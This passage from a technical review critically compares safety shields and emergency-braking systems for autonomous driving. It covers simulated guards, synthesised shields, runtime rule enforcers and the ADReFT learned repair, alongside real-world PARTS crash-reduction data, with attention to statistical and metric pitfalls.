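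If the percentages refer to 300 runs (100 routes with three seeds), pedestrian collisions fell from 19 to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance. The runs also repeat the same 100 routes, so they provide less independent evidence than 300 different routes would.

A more basic weakness is that the researchers ran only the guarded policy themselves and took the unguarded Fail2Drive scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The network's weights are the same, but differences in hardware, software or random simulator events could have changed the scores. Rerunning the unguarded policy would have shown whether they did, and would have required no training. A gain of 10.6 points is probably too large to be an artefact of this kind, but the smaller differences might be.

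Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also stress that the guard reduces the performance lost on unfamiliar scenes. The loss, measured by the harmonic mean of Driving Score and success rate, fell from 18.4% to 9.8%. Part of this reduction comes from the guarded policy's lower score on familiar scenes. Compared with the unguarded policy's score on familiar scenes, the guarded policy's loss would be 12.1%.

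### How a score can hide prevented crashes

On unfamiliar scenes, the guard halved pedestrian collisions but raised the Driving Score by only half a point. A score that rewards progress can hide a drop in collisions because a car that crashes and continues may get further than one that stops.

Suppose a score equals the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 if there was a collision. An unguarded car that scrapes a barrier halfway along the route and then finishes scores 60. A guarded car that stops in front of the barrier and never gets past it scores 50, so preventing the collision lowers the score. If the guarded car gets past the barrier and finishes, it scores 100. The guard therefore avoids lowering the average score only if at least one in five of the cars it stops eventually finishes.

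Success rate avoids part of this problem, because a crashed car fails however far it gets. But a car that waits until time runs out also fails, so success rate does not distinguish caution from a crash either. It also ignores some delays. With the guard, 81.3% of routes counted as successes even though 92.0% had a minimum-speed infraction.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues use the harmonic mean as their main measure because it stays close to the weaker of the two scores. It penalises both reckless and very slow driving, but it can't distinguish a crash from a timeout because neither score does. They also suggest that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different outcomes. The simplest way is to report the number of collisions, their severity and the time lost separately.

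Counting violations per episode causes the opposite problem, because it favours cars that hardly move. In Wasif and colleagues' comparison, a policy that imitated recorded driving had 1.05 violations per episode, against 4.12 for PPO, but it reached the goal in 1% of episodes, against 67% for PPO. If return is a rough stand-in for distance, the imitation policy had about 2.9 violations per 100 points of return and PPO about 1.3. To a lesser extent, counting per episode also favours the version of RAIL without a penalty for shielding, which had slightly fewer violations than full RAIL but drove 27% more slowly and reached the goal less often.

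### A synthesised shield against an emergency brake

*Towards Responsible AI* compares a synthesised shield with a hand-written rule on the same driving agent. The agent parks a simulated car while pedestrians walk around the car park. The hand-written rule is an automatic emergency brake based only on the time to collision.

The synthesised shield uses a probabilistic model of the car and one pedestrian. It allows a throttle or brake command if the probability of avoiding a collision over the next few steps is at least a set fraction of the best achievable probability. With several pedestrians nearby, the car runs one shield for each and may only execute commands that every shield allows. This keeps each model small, but in theory two shields could have no allowed command in common. That did not happen in the tests, where the car was slow enough that full braking was typically safe.

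The experiment used 20 random arrangements of pedestrians and ran each for 20 seconds with the emergency brake, the shield or both. When both were triggered, the brake had priority.

| Average over 20 arrangements | Emergency brake | Shield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 4.07 m | 3.95 m |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Acceleration (absolute value) | 0.49 m/s² | 0.36 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² |
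| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ |
| Distance to parking space | 13.2 m | 12.8 m | 14.2 m |

The shield gave a smoother ride than the brake and kept about the same distance from pedestrians. However, jerk varied widely between arrangements, with a standard deviation of 0.80 for the brake and 0.65 for the shield. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference of 0.35 in mean jerk is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Comparing the two systems arrangement by arrangement might give a clearer result.

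The thesis gives no collision counts, because the tests were set up so that the car would crash unless the safety system acted. It therefore compares comfort and efficiency, and does not show which system is safer.

The comparison also doesn't show that synthesis made the ride smoother. In the thesis's example, the shield braked earlier and more gently than the emergency brake, but a hand-written speed cap can do this too if its formula assumes gentle braking. A fairer comparison would use a cap that depends on speed and stopping distance, has the same information about pedestrians as the shield, and is tuned on separate scenes.

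Using both systems together gave the heaviest braking and left the car furthest from its parking space, although the shield reduced the share of time the emergency brake was active from 19% to 8%. Two safety systems that each work well alone can make a car brake too much when combined.

### Hand-written rules on a simulated highway

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested hand-written rules in many more runs. Their enforcer brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the RSS distance. A stricter version always requires the gap needed in the worst case, when the car is at top speed and the vehicle ahead is stationary. On a three-lane highway, the enforcer also accelerates when the gap is large and moves to the right when that lane is free.

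The experiments used ordinary learned agents, which were penalised for collisions in training, and adversarial learned agents, which were rewarded for them. Each combination of agent, road and rule had 50 runs with one decision per second and 50 with two. The table combines both sets of runs, with distances averaged over the two rates. A run lasted 100 seconds unless the car crashed.

| Agent and road | Rule | Crashes without rule | Crashes with rule | Distance without rule | Distance with rule |
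|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one lane | RSS distance | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.98 km | 0.94 km |
| Ordinary, one lane | Worst-case distance | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.98 km | 0.07 km |
| Ordinary, three lanes | RSS, accelerate, keep right | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.97 km | 2.02 km |
| Adversarial, one lane | RSS distance | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.08 km | 1.48 km |
| Adversarial, three lanes | RSS, accelerate, keep right | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.40 km | 2.01 km |

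Across all the tests, there were 210 crashes without the enforcer and one with it. Of the 210, 200 involved agents that had learned to crash. Those runs show that the rules can contain a very bad policy, which is useful in a shield. For a policy meant to drive well, the relevant result is that crashes on three lanes fell from 10 to none, a clear improvement achieved without reducing the distance driven.

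On three lanes, however, the enforcer changed almost half of the ordinary agent's commands. It also controlled when the car sped up and changed lanes, so it had taken over much of the planning. The combined system achieved the good distances, so they don't show that a shield that only brakes would be equally harmless.

Intervention counts can be misleading. The worst-case rule changed only about 15% of the ordinary agent's commands but cut the distance the agent travelled by more than 90%. The rule braked until the vehicle ahead was out of sight, and then it no longer applied. With nothing in view, the agent itself slowed down and stopped. The adversarial agent always commanded acceleration, so it covered about 1.3 kilometres under the same rule. How much a shield reduces performance therefore depends on how the policy reacts to the situations the shield creates.

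The one crash with the enforcer happened because the simulator reported only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the car in the agent's own lane was not among them until the agent had overtaken another vehicle. With one decision per second, the enforcer then reacted too late. Bombarda and colleagues had used a model checker to prove that the enforcer orders braking whenever the measured gap is too small, but the proof does not guarantee that the measurement includes the right vehicle or that there is still time to brake.

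### A learned repair against a time-to-collision rule

*ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to decide when to brake, using earlier failures of a driving system. The network first learned to recognise the last three seconds before a collision and moments when an obstacle was less than a metre away, and to brake fully in both cases. Reinforcement learning then taught it to brake less hard when that was enough. The network can replace a command only with a more cautious one, and it does not steer.

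Cheng and colleagues tested ADReFT in CARLA on Roach, a learned driving policy, and Pylot, a driving system with separate modules for prediction, planning and control. For each system, they collected 200 scenarios that ended in a collision and 200 that did not, from turns, junctions, motorway exits and merges. They compared ADReFT with a hand-written time-to-collision rule that could choose from the same throttle and brake commands, and with random changes to the commands.

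| System | Method | Collisions prevented | New failures in safe scenarios | Average change to the command (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random changes | 27.0% | 6.5% | 0.78 |
| Roach | Time-to-collision rule | 58.0% | 3.0% | 1.11 |
| Roach | ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 0.77 |
| Pylot | Random changes | 16.5% | 2.5% | 1.20 |
| Pylot | Time-to-collision rule | 42.0% | 1.5% | 0.91 |
| Pylot | ADReFT | 78.5% | 2.5% | 0.72 |

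ADReFT prevented many more collisions than the hand-written rule, with milder corrections. The rule's success varied greatly with the situation. For Pylot, the rule prevented 75% of collisions when merging but only 5% in left turns, where the danger often comes from the side or from oncoming traffic. The paper does not give the rule's threshold, so better tuning might have improved its results.

Random changes prevented up to a quarter of the collisions. Many of these collisions must have depended on precise timing, so almost any disturbance prevented them. All the prevention rates are therefore higher than they would be for collisions that are harder to disrupt.

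Half of the test scenarios ended in a collision without help, far more than in normal driving. New failures matter much more when most trips are safe. The next table applies Roach's rates to 1,000 trips, assuming each new failure is a crash.

| Crashes without help | Crashes with the rule | Crashes with ADReFT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 59 |
| 50 | 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 34 | 55 |

At a baseline of 10 crashes per 1,000 trips, both methods would do more harm than good, and ADReFT would do more harm than the rule. The real effect should be less severe, because even the safe scenarios came from difficult traffic, and ordinary trips have fewer occasions for a harmful intervention. The new failures are also few, 11 for ADReFT and 6 for the rule, so their rates are uncertain. Still, a test in which half the scenarios are crashes cannot establish that a shield makes everyday driving safer.

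Cheng and colleagues gave both driving systems perfect information about their surroundings from the simulator to study bad decisions separately from bad perception. In a real car, missed obstacles and false detections would probably affect both systems.

### Emergency braking on real roads

Among systems with extensive data from real traffic, automatic emergency braking is the most similar to a brake bias. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, studied it in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which combines the equipment records of 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with police reports from 16 US states.

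Cars with emergency braking may be driven more or less than cars without it. To correct for this, PARTS compares the number of crashes that the system could prevent with the number of control crashes, which it could not. If cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 control crashes, and cars with it do so 51 times, the estimated reduction is 49%. The analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

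| System and type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking: all crashes into the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Emergency braking: those with moderate or worse injuries | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Emergency braking: those with serious or fatal injuries | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking: injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users | 8.5% | 3.6% to 13.2% |
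| Lane-departure warning with lane keeping: single-vehicle road departures | 5.3% | 3.1% to 7.4% |

The estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front grew from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* also reports a 50% reduction from a separate check based on the mileage of individual vehicles. This agreement makes it less likely that the main result is an artefact of the control crashes. PARTS's follow-up, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, examines how performance varies by driver, road and weather, but does not re-estimate the overall reduction.

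High speeds and impaired drivers may explain the smaller effect on serious and fatal crashes, according to PARTS. The effect of speed fits the earlier calculations, in which braking a fixed time before impact stopped a slow car but not a fast one.

The pedestrian figures give reason for caution about simulated results. Pedestrian emergency braking prevented 8.5% of injury crashes on real roads, while the neuro-symbolic guard halved pedestrian collisions in CARLA. These figures come from different systems in different situations, but real pedestrians are often harder to detect and predict than simulated ones. Lane keeping also had a small effect, and a warning without steering had no statistically significant effect.

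These data show that simple braking systems can prevent many crashes with real sensors, roads and traffic. They do not show how much a brake bias would help a learned policy, mainly because emergency braking corrects human mistakes. It is most useful when a driver looks away or reacts late. A learned policy processes sensor data continuously and fails for other reasons, such as misclassifying an unfamiliar object. If the policy already brakes reliably for the vehicle in front, a brake bias would prevent fewer such crashes. A human driver also sees the road independently of the braking system's sensors, so the two are less likely to miss the same obstacle. A shield that uses detections from the policy's own network lacks this independence.

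The 49% figure covers only crashes in which the equipped car hits the one in front, so it also leaves out crashes in which the equipped car brakes for no reason and another vehicle hits it from behind.

The vehicle records show whether a car left the factory with emergency braking, but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had turned it off, the system may be more effective when it is on than the figures suggest.
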